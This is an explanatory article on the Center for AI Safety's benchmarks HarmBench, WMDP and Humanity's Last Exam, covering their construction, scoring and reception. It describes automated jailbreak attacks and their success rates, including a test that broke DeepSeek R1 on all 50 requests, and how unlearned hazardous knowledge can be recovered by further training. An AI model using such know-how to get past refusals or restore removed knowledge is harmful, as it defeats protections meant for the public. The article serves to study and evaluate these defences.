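# The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, 2024 to 2025: how they were built, what they found and how they were received

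## Why the Center for AI Safety builds benchmarks, and how HarmBench tests refusal

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that researches large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, trains newcomers to the field and campaigns for safety standards. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist with a doctorate from UC Berkeley, directs it. CAIS also builds benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models.

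Hendrycks had already written one of the most widely used benchmarks, MMLU (2020), which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, got about 44 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Developers adopted MMLU as a standard measure of general knowledge, and by 2024 the best models scored around 90 percent. MMLU had reached saturation, meaning that the best models scored too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) listed two offshoots of MMLU under "historical benchmarks" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Public tests also suffer from contamination, which occurs when a model sees the questions or answers in training, or finds them by web search during the test, and so gets an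 inflated score.

CAIS and its partners released five tests within fifteen months: HarmBench, on refusal of harmful requests (February 2024); WMDP, on hazardous knowledge (March 2024); Humanity's Last Exam, on expert academic questions (January 2025); MASK, on honesty (March 2025); and the Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory troubleshooting (April 2025). Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, partnered on Humanity's Last Exam and MASK. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, partnered on the virology test.

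Some of these people have interests in the industry they measure. Scale AI's customers build models that the tests rank. Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI on safety since 2023 for a symbolic one-dollar salary and no equity, according to *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from SCAI, a Singapore conference on AI. In March 2025 he published a strategy paper with Alexandr Wang, then Scale AI's chief executive.

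*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a CAIS paper, describes a benchmark as an implicit competition among developers and as a diagnosis that can guide policy. A safety organisation that writes benchmarks therefore gets some say over where research effort and funding go.

### The problem of incomparable results

Developers train their models to refuse requests for harmful output such as malware or harassment. Red teaming tests a model by trying to make it produce such output anyway. By 2023 researchers had automated much of this work, and they reported a separate success rate for each new attack method.

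The figures in the earlier papers could not be compared because the papers tested models in different ways. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, counted at least nine different set-ups. One group used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Another used 50 of those requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. A third used 40 requests and graded the answers by hand.

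Two groups using the same requests and graders could still measure different success rates, because each chose its own limit on the length of the model's answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that this setting alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30 percent when the grader only looks for phrases. If an answer starts helpfully but turns into a refusal two paragraphs later, such a grader counts it as a failed attack only if the limit is long enough to include the refusal. HarmBench therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), which is long enough for the measured rate to stabilize.

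### The 510 requests

To write the requests, which they call behaviours, Mazeika and colleagues collected the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, had GPT-4 condense them, and then drafted by hand things that most people would not want a public model to do. The result has four functional categories:

- 200 standard behaviours, which are self-contained requests of the kind that earlier datasets held;
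- 100 copyright behaviours, which call for the text of protected books or song lyrics;
- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with background material, such as the profile of an invented voter and a request for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes;
- 110 multimodal behaviours, which come with an image, such as a photograph of a lock and a question about how to get past it.

The contextual requests respond to a criticism of older datasets, that a model which complies with their requests reveals little that a search engine would not. One of the authors searched Google for 20 random requests from each of three datasets and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, 55 percent of those from MaliciousInstruct, another older set, and none of HarmBench's contextual requests. The authors also removed requests with a common innocent purpose, such as writing encryption code,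 because no sensible developer would want a model to refuse them.

### From request to score

The evaluation runs in three steps. A red-teaming method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts. The model under test answers each prompt, always choosing its most probable next token, so that a repeat run gives the same answer. A classifier, which is itself a language model, then reads the answer and returns 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that end in a 1. For a behaviour y, a red-teaming method g and a model f:

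ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the prompts the method produces for the behaviour, f_T(x_i) is the model's answer at a fixed length of T tokens, and c is the classifier's verdict. If a method produces five prompts for one request and the verdicts are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the rate is 2/5, or 40 percent. If all five prompts for another request fail, the method's average over the two requests is 20 percent.

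HarmBench scores an answer as 1 if the model attempts the harmful task, even if it does it badly. For example, a model that tries to write malicious code has complied even if the code is full of bugs. Without this rule, a weak model would look safe because it is incompetent. The exception is copyright, where the software compares digital fingerprints of the answer with those of the protected text and counts only actual reproduction.

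The classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B, Meta's open model, fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time on the validation set, against 88 percent for a GPT-4 grader from earlier work and 70 percent for the search for refusal phrases. On random harmless paragraphs, the phrase search was right only 28 percent of the time, because such paragraphs usually contain no refusal and so were counted as successful attacks.

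Attackers and defenders both have a reason to game such a metric, so Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and kept 410 for the test. They also supplied a separate classifier for development and forbade tuning on the test requests or anything with the same meaning. The requests are public, so the ban depends on good faith.

### What the first comparison found

HarmBench tested 18 red-teaming methods against 33 models and defences. Each method did badly against at least one model, but no model resisted all of them. Stopping one attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop others. The attacks also succeeded considerably more often on contextual requests than on the rest, which is a bit worrying because a search engine cannot supply the answers to those requests.

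Mazeika and colleagues found no link between a model's size and how hard it was to break within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Earlier work had suggested that larger models are harder to break. The families differed a lot from one another, which suggests that robustness depends on training data and procedure. The largest models did worse only on copyright, probably because small models cannot reproduce the texts. These results cover models available by early 2024, so they are weak evidence about the frontier systems of 2026.

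The paper also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a form of adversarial training. While the model trains, an automated attacker keeps updating a pool of hostile prompts against it, and the training pushes the model away from compliance and towards a fixed refusal. The training also includes ordinary conversation data to keep the model useful. Attacks of the kind used in training succeeded 5.9 percent of the time against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.8 percent for the 7B version of Llama 2 and 30.2 percent for the 13B version. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike those used in training. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, the model scored 6.0, while a comparable model without the defence scored 6.5. The paper describes general performance as preserved, despite the half-point difference.

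### DeepSeek and the 100 percent headline

HarmBench reached the general press a year after its release, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek was in the news for its reasoning model R1. On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a security test of R1 that its staff had run with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviours and used an automated attack to get R1 to comply with all 50, for under $50 in total. In the Fortune article *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) compared that result with a 26 percent attack success rate for OpenAI's o1-preview.

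The remaining models got less attention. SecurityWeek reported that their rates ranged from 36 to 96 percent. On 50 requests, 96 percent is 48 successful attacks, two fewer than for R1. If a model's true rate were 96 percent, all 50 attacks would succeed about one time in eight. The gap between R1 and the next-worst model could therefore easily be luck, though the gap between R1 and o1-preview is real.

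Cisco also counted differently from HarmBench. Its rate is the share of requests for which the attack found at least one prompt that worked. The request in the worked example above, with two successes in five prompts, scores 40 percent by HarmBench's formula and 100 percent by Cisco's. Cisco's team used automatic refusal detection with human checks, and the post does not mention HarmBench's classifier. Its numbers therefore cannot be compared directly with those of Mazeika and colleagues, even though the requests are the same. Cisco also has a commercial interest, because it sells a product for this sort of testing and the post recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails.

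Later government work supports the direction of the result, though not the exact figure. In September 2025 NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that a newer version, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

### Can the grader be trusted?

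Researchers still use HarmBench, but they often take its requests without following the procedure meant to make results comparable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse selectively, reports HarmBench results from two graders, neither of them HarmBench's own. It lists 602 HarmBench items, which matches neither the original 510 behaviours nor the 400 text ones. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that the older AdvBench was the most reused dataset. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from attack success rates still rest on apples-to-oranges comparisons, the problem HarmBench was meant to solve.

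Most of the criticism concerns automatic grading. Wan and colleagues gave eight automatic graders, including HarmBench's classifier, the same 1,040 answers to AdvBench requests. The first author had labelled the answers by hand and found 48 successes. HarmBench's classifier missed 21 of these and counted 6 answers that the first author had not. Most of the misses were on Llama 3 and involved requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. As a result, the classifier made Llama 3 look more resistant than Llama 2, with success rates of 1.9 and 4.4 percent, while the hand labels show little difference, at 5.0 and 4.2 percent. The hand labels are one person's judgments, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth. Some of the disagreement is also about what counts as harm. For example, two graders classed an absurd story about pirates as violent content,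 while HarmBench's classed it as parody.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found errors in the other direction. On 596 human-labelled answers from HarmBench's validation set, a purpose-built safety classifier caught 97 percent of the attacks that people had marked as successful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false positive. General chat models used as graders missed between 35 and 94 percent of the successful attacks, depending on the model.

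*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the harshest criticism. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers to 100 HarmBench requests, from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, the accuracy of HarmBench's classifier ranged from 45 percent on one model's answers to plain requests to 58 percent on another's. But people labelled only answers that a different automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, the answers any grader gets right. The result is therefore weak evidence of a grader's accuracy over all answers. It does show that the attack successes a grader reports need checking, especially for attacks that try thousands of times and stop at the first answer flagged as harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the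 lowest after correction for false alarms.

A difference of a few points between two models on HarmBench therefore means very little unless someone has read a sample of the answers, and even human readers may disagree about them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers, who said it is difficult to get human raters to agree on safety concepts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for robust probabilistic metrics. HarmBench does not provide these because it uses a single fixed answer per prompt.

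HarmBench scores can also be distorted by contamination. A developer who puts the public requests, or close paraphrases of them, into refusal training will get a lower attack success rate without necessarily getting a safer model. Researchers do check for overlap, but not always by HarmBench's standard, which excludes requests with the same meaning as well as those with the same wording. *HARC* (2026), on another method of safety training, reports that one training set in its comparison overlapped with the attack tests in topic but not in exact wording.

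CAISI partly avoids both problems. Its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, used 30 private requests about cyberattacks and scored both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail each answer contained. The most effective public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. A rule that counts any attempt to comply would still score such an answer as a success for the attacker.

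### Safetywashing: CAIS's own criterion

Even with a perfect grader, a safety benchmark might measure only how capable a model is. In July 2024, Ren and colleagues proposed a way to detect benchmarks that enable "safetywashing", their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety.

The researchers started with 26 chat models and 12 capability tests, including MMLU. They put all the tests on one scale and found the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounts for about 71 percent of the variation, and each model's value on it is that model's capabilities score. The large Mixtral 8x22B gets 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B gets −7.56. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by safety and by capabilities score and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Identical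 rankings give 100 percent, unrelated ones about zero, and exactly reversed ones −100 percent.

For comparison, the capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and the authors call anything below 40 low.

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
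| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, under three kinds of attack | Refusal | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, but HarmBench did not. More capable models were, if anything, somewhat easier to break, so a developer cannot raise a HarmBench score simply by building a bigger model. That result is convenient for CAIS, but the same method found that ETHICS, whose lead author is Hendrycks, did track capability closely.

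The choice of metric can affect how closely a measure of calibration correlates with accuracy. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, had a 20 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU. The Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation because its formula also includes accuracy. A company could therefore present a better Brier score as progress in honesty about uncertainty when its model had only learned more facts.

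The main objection to judging safety benchmarks by their correlation with capability is that a broken test can pass, since random scores would correlate with nothing. Ren and colleagues concede that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and later evidence makes the concession look important. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests labeled as measuring the same thing often rank the models quite differently. They allow that the test designers may just mean different things by the same word. In that case, a low correlation with capability shows that a test measures something other than capability, but not what it measures.

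The criterion can also reject an accurate test. More capable models may really be more truthful, in which case scores on an accurate test of truthfulness would rise with capability. Ren and colleagues reply that safety researchers should work only on problems that scaling won't fix. That is reasonable advice for choosing what to research, but it is less help to a regulator or customer who needs to know whether a particular model tells the truth, whatever the reason.

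A benchmark's correlation with capability can also change over time. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI, an older test of language understanding built from questions that models of its day got wrong, may once have measured something distinct from capability. Among the chat models of 2024, its correlation with capability was 81.5 percent. They recommend that developers recheck such figures regularly as training methods change. HarmBench's own figures come from the same set of 2024 models.

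## WMDP: measuring hazardous knowledge and trying to remove it

HarmBench measures refusal, but how much a user gains from a successful jailbreak depends on the model's hazardous knowledge. In March 2024 CAIS and Scale AI released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which tests that knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry.

The White House had named biological, chemical and cyber misuse as risks in its October 2023 executive order on AI, and AI companies and government institutes were writing tests for them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) objected in *The WMDP Benchmark* that these tests were private and covered only a few specific routes to an attack, so outside researchers could not use them to work on reducing the risks. A November 2026 revision of the paper cites the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan instead of the executive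 order.

### Questions that are safe to publish

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, starting from threat models, which describe how someone could use an AI model's knowledge to work toward an attack. The cybersecurity threat model follows an intrusion from scouting the target to keeping control of it. The chemistry threat model runs from obtaining materials to using the finished weapon. Biology has six topics, including dual-use virology, which is work that can serve both legitimate research and harm. More than 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and preparing the attack, a stage that Li and colleagues thought AI could open to less skilled people.

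Publishing a list of truly dangerous questions and answers would be hazardous, so WMDP uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous abilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs*, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and emulations of hazardous information. The assumption is that a model that knows the dangerous material will usually know this related material too, and that removing the related knowledge will also remove the dangerous knowledge.

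The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the dataset for compliance with US export controls.

Li and colleagues also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive and kept private. They tested two open models on these questions before and after trying to remove the models' hazardous knowledge, and both times accuracy was similar to that on the public questions. This is decent evidence that the proxy works for biology. But the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones, and there was no such check for chemistry or computer security.

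Another objection is that attackers may be limited by materials and equipment rather than by knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those limits, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around them. They add that knowing about worse threats raises the expected damage even if the limits remain.

The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gave a total of 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on computer security and 412 on chemistry. The version in the ICML proceedings, *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. The paper's tables show where questions were cut but not why. Questions on viral vectors fell from 345 to 228, and those that require the model to read low-level program code fell from 410 to 283. Scores from the first weeks are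 therefore not strictly comparable with later ones.

### From CUT to RMU

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves the knowledge in place, so a jailbreak can still extract it. CAIS wanted unlearning to provide protection when refusals fail.

The paper's first version introduced a method called Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT gave a model two prompts, one calling it a novice at a hazardous topic and the other calling it an expert, and recorded its activations (the numbers passed between its layers) for each. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave a direction that supposedly represented not knowing the topic. Training then pushed the model's activations in that direction whenever it processed hazardous text.

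In further experiments, Li and colleagues found that this explanation was wrong and that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, regardless of direction. They replaced the novice direction with a random one, and the resulting simpler method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), performed as well as CUT.

RMU needs two collections of text and none of the test questions. For biology, the hazardous collection consists of published papers, including those from which the experts wrote the questions. For computer security it consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The ordinary collection is Wikipedia text. The procedure then runs as follows:

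1. Copy the model, and keep one copy frozen for reference.
2. Draw a random direction once and keep it for the whole run.
3. Feed the other copy a hazardous passage and measure how far its activations are from a large vector in the random direction.
4. Feed both copies an ordinary passage and measure how far apart their activations are.
5. Adjust the weights of the unfrozen copy to shrink both distances, and repeat for a few hundred batches of text, alternating between biology and computer security.

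The quantity that training reduces, the loss, has two parts:

L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of hazardous passages

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² over the tokens t of ordinary passages

M_updated(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer of the model being trained when it reads token t, and M_frozen(t) is the same list in the frozen copy. The double bars with the exponent stand for squared distance. The random direction u has length 1, and c sets the length of the target vector. The weight α sets how much preserving ordinary behaviour counts relative to disrupting hazardous knowledge. For Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, Li and colleagues chose the seventh layer, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

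After training, the later layers receive something close to noise when the text is about a hazardous topic, and they cannot use it to produce an answer. Their input is roughly unchanged for ordinary text.

### What the model lost

The paper compared RMU with three existing unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
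| Original | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 5.48 |

Every question has four options, so a model that picks at random scores about 25 percent. RMU brought both scores close to that level, while the older methods removed less of the hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general ability. On 1,273 questions, a random guesser's score typically varies by a little over one point, so 31.2 percent is still above chance. CAIS's announcement described CUT's result as random chance, although CUT scored 29.3 percent on biology.

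Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score fell by one point, but its scores in some subjects fell much further. On MMLU's introductory virology questions, it dropped from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, and on computer security from 65.0 to 45.0. College biology fell by only about five points. RMU had therefore removed much of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects along with the hazardous material, which would affect ordinary users such as nursing students asking about viruses. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model.

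The researchers left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to a model's general ability. They used the chemistry questions only to measure hazardous knowledge.

### Removed or suppressed?

A model that scores 25 percent may still hold knowledge that the test doesn't detect. Li and colleagues checked for this by training simple classifiers to read the right answer from the unlearned model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance. The researchers also ran an automated jailbreak on one biology prompt and one security prompt. It broke the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, within 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had drawn only gibberish from the unlearned version. The experiment used only two prompts, and the paper describes it as qualitative.

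Tests in the WMDP paper also showed that further training brought the cybersecurity knowledge back, so unlearning does not protect a model whose weights anyone can download. The Center for AI Safety said so in its newsletter at release, but argued that the method still suits closed models, whose owners can apply unlearning again after a customer has fine-tuned them.

Later studies found that much of the supposedly removed knowledge was only suppressed and that people could recover it.

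WMDP nevertheless became a standard test for unlearning research, and researchers still use it. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a method that uses refusal rules in the model's context, describes WMDP as measuring whether a model can be prevented from disclosing dangerous information, which is a more modest aim than removing the information.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP security score from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while MMLU fell from 58.90 to 58.05. The knowledge must still be in the weights, yet the WMDP score is slightly lower than RMU's. A WMDP score near 25 percent therefore cannot establish that a model has lost any knowledge. The score is also a poor way to rank good unlearning methods, because they all end up within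 a few points of 25 percent.

Researchers have tried to make the removal more durable. Circuit breaking, whose lead author Andy Zou also worked on WMDP, trains a model so that its activations on harmful text lie at right angles to the original ones. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training to bring out hidden knowledge, then trains against whatever appears. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested circuit breaking alone and with latent adversarial training. Both versions worked well on WMDP at first, but the protection faded quickly under further training, even on harmless text. They suspect that methods applied after the main training rarely affect the knowledge itself.

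### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the material at all. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary web and academic text and others on the same text after filtering.

The filter first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the biology papers CAIS collected for unlearning. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 91 percent of the total, go straight into training. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that resemble the hazardous papers. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

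The "strong" version skips the classifier and removes every document the word list flags, which was 8.42 percent of documents in the main phase of training. The "weak" version does the same in that phase but uses the classifier in the final phase. In validation, the list caught about 98 percent of the relevant papers, but roughly half of what it flagged was irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they found no loss of ability outside biology.

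The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge much better than the others. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking models could take. The authors say this is not a very large amount of training in absolute terms. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good training text, and point out that WMDP, a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

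Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well, although a person using a search tool could also find such a passage themselves. Models with circuit breaking did not do well, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence in the study withstood a combination of attacks.

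The filter's word list comes from the collection that includes the source papers for WMDP's biology questions, and those same questions are the study's main measure of success. The filter was therefore bound to do well on them, and it is unclear how well it would block hazardous knowledge that WMDP doesn't cover. The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, since the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one had passed 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

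### Answers without questions

While checking their measurements, O'Brien and colleagues found that many of WMDP's biology questions can be guessed from the answer options alone. Always choosing the longest option gets 46 percent of them right. Three language models that were shown only the four options scored between 50 and 55 percent, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81 percent. One of the models had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before WMDP came out, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

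The authors set these questions aside and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. Filtering lowered the scores on both groups:

| Model | All biology questions | The 405 shortcut questions | The 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

The unfiltered model scores 53 percent overall, about twice the guessing rate, but only 43 percent on the robust questions. The strong version of the filter lowered scores by 24 points on the shortcut questions and by under 9 on the robust ones. If the 405 shortcut questions could be answered from their form alone, removing biology from the training data should have made little difference to them. Models may sometimes pick the right answer without seeing the question because they recognise a true statement among false ones. Or using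 the shortcuts may take some familiarity with biology. O'Brien and colleagues give that explanation for why WMDP scores often rose when they trained models on deliberately false biology texts meant to mislead them.

The shortcuts also help interpret RMU's result. Someone who knows no virology can score 46 percent by picking the longest option, while Zephyr-7B scores only 31 percent after RMU. This fits the view that RMU disrupts the model's ability to read such text rather than deleting particular facts.

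### WMDP in 2026

Developers still report WMDP scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Meta's programming model, Code World Model, with three other open models from 2025. On biology, Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4 percent, gpt-oss-120b 86.3, Qwen3-Coder 83.2 and Code World Model 78.1. GPT-4 had scored 82.2 in the original paper. The top two are level within the margin of error, so the biology part is close to saturation, even though stronger models now exist. Chemistry scores were lower, from 64.6 to 76.5 percent, which leaves slightly more room for improvement. Amazon's *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports 71 percent on chemistry for this lightweight model, compared with 66 for the earlier Nova Premier.

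A high WMDP score shows that a model knows the published science related to a danger. Such knowledge comes with general ability. The four original models in the WMDP paper rank in the same order on WMDP biology as on MMLU, which is the pattern that CAIS's work on safetywashing warns about. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still includes the chemistry questions, but cautions that they don't test whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task. WMDP also doesn't measure practical laboratory skill, which CAIS and SecureBio later addressed with the Virology Capabilities Test.

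A low score is harder to interpret. The model may never have learned the material, or it may have declined to answer, as gpt-oss-120b did on 1.7 percent of the chemistry questions. It may also have gone through unlearning that someone else can undo. Reversible unlearning may be acceptable in a closed model, because the developer controls the weights and can repeat the process. If anyone can download the model, its WMDP score needs to come with tests of how easily further training restores the knowledge.

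## Humanity's Last Exam: construction, scores and disputed answers

By late 2024 the usual tests of general knowledge could no longer separate the leading models. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, Hendrycks has said the idea for a harder test came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing tests such as MMLU were too easy. In September 2024 CAIS and Scale AI asked specialists around the world to submit very difficult questions. They released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed account, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in 2026.

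The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Each contributor supplied a question, its answer, a written solution, and their own name and institution. The question had to be original and hard to look up, with one short answer that specialists in the field would accept. The organisers refused open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything about weapons of mass destruction. Selection then went as follows:

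1. Several leading models tried the question. It went forward only if they failed or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field graded each question and suggested improvements. About 6,000 candidates remained.
3. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions from those rated good or outstanding.

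The launch version of the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to report problems and removed some questions. Scale AI says replacements for some of these came from a backup pool. The final public set has 2,500 questions. The organisers keep a separate set private to check whether a model does suspiciously better on the public questions.

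Mathematics makes up 41 percent of the exam, biology and medicine 11 percent, computer science 10 percent and chemistry 7 percent. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, engineering and a mixed category make up the rest. About 14 percent of the questions need an image. Roughly a quarter are multiple choice with at least five options, and the others require an exact short answer.

One published sample question describes a small oval bone that hummingbirds have in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches. Test-takers must say how many paired tendons this bone supports. The answer is a single number, which is easy to grade, but few people other than specialists in bird anatomy would know it. Many of the mathematics questions depend more on long reasoning than on a rare fact.

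### What the filter does to the scores

GPT-4o got 2.7 percent of the final public questions right, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got 8.0 percent. The *Nature* paper says the scores are low partly by design, because the organisers rejected questions that models of the time could answer. The scores are above zero only because models answer inconsistently and sometimes guess right. The paper therefore warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

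GPT-4o's score of 2.7 percent doesn't measure how much academic knowledge it lacked. Contributors may have submitted thousands of expert-level questions that it answered correctly, and the exam excludes all of them. The paper also describes a marked gap between models and human experts, but its table of results lists only models.

The filter also lowers the scores of 2024 models more than those of later ones, which exaggerates the first jump. This effect has limits, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam and still scored only 7.8 percent.

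The test also measures calibration error. Each model gives a confidence between 0 and 100 percent with every answer. The standard calculation sorts the N answers into groups with similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group b, which has n_b answers:

calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

A model that claims 92 percent confidence every time and is right 3 percent of the time has an error of 89 points.

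| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

Adding the two columns gives a rough estimate of each model's average confidence: around 90 percent for GPT-4o, about 94 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 75 for GPT-5. Gemini's calibration error seems to be lower than GPT-4o's only because Gemini got more answers right, while GPT-5 also expressed less confidence. Gemini's result shows that calibration error can fall through higher accuracy alone, the same weakness that CAIS's safetywashing paper found in the Brier score.

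The *Nature* paper also sorted the answers of six reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, and the paper concludes that a larger reasoning budget is not always better. However, the hardest questions probably also draw the longest answers, so the fall may be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to the extra reasoning.

### The climb past 50 percent

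Later scores come from several testers, some of whom let the model search the web and run code. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* collects scores obtained with these tools. An extract from Anthropic's model card, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Claude Mythos Preview's scores with and without them. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on the 2,158 questions that need no image and publishes the results in its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*.

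| Model or system | Without tools | With tools | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25.3% | | *Nature* paper |
| Zoom Federated AI (December 2025) | | 53.0% | Zoom |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | | 53.4% | Zoom |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | | 54.7% | Zoom |
| Claude Opus 5 (August 2026 leaderboard) | 54.9% | | Artificial Analysis |
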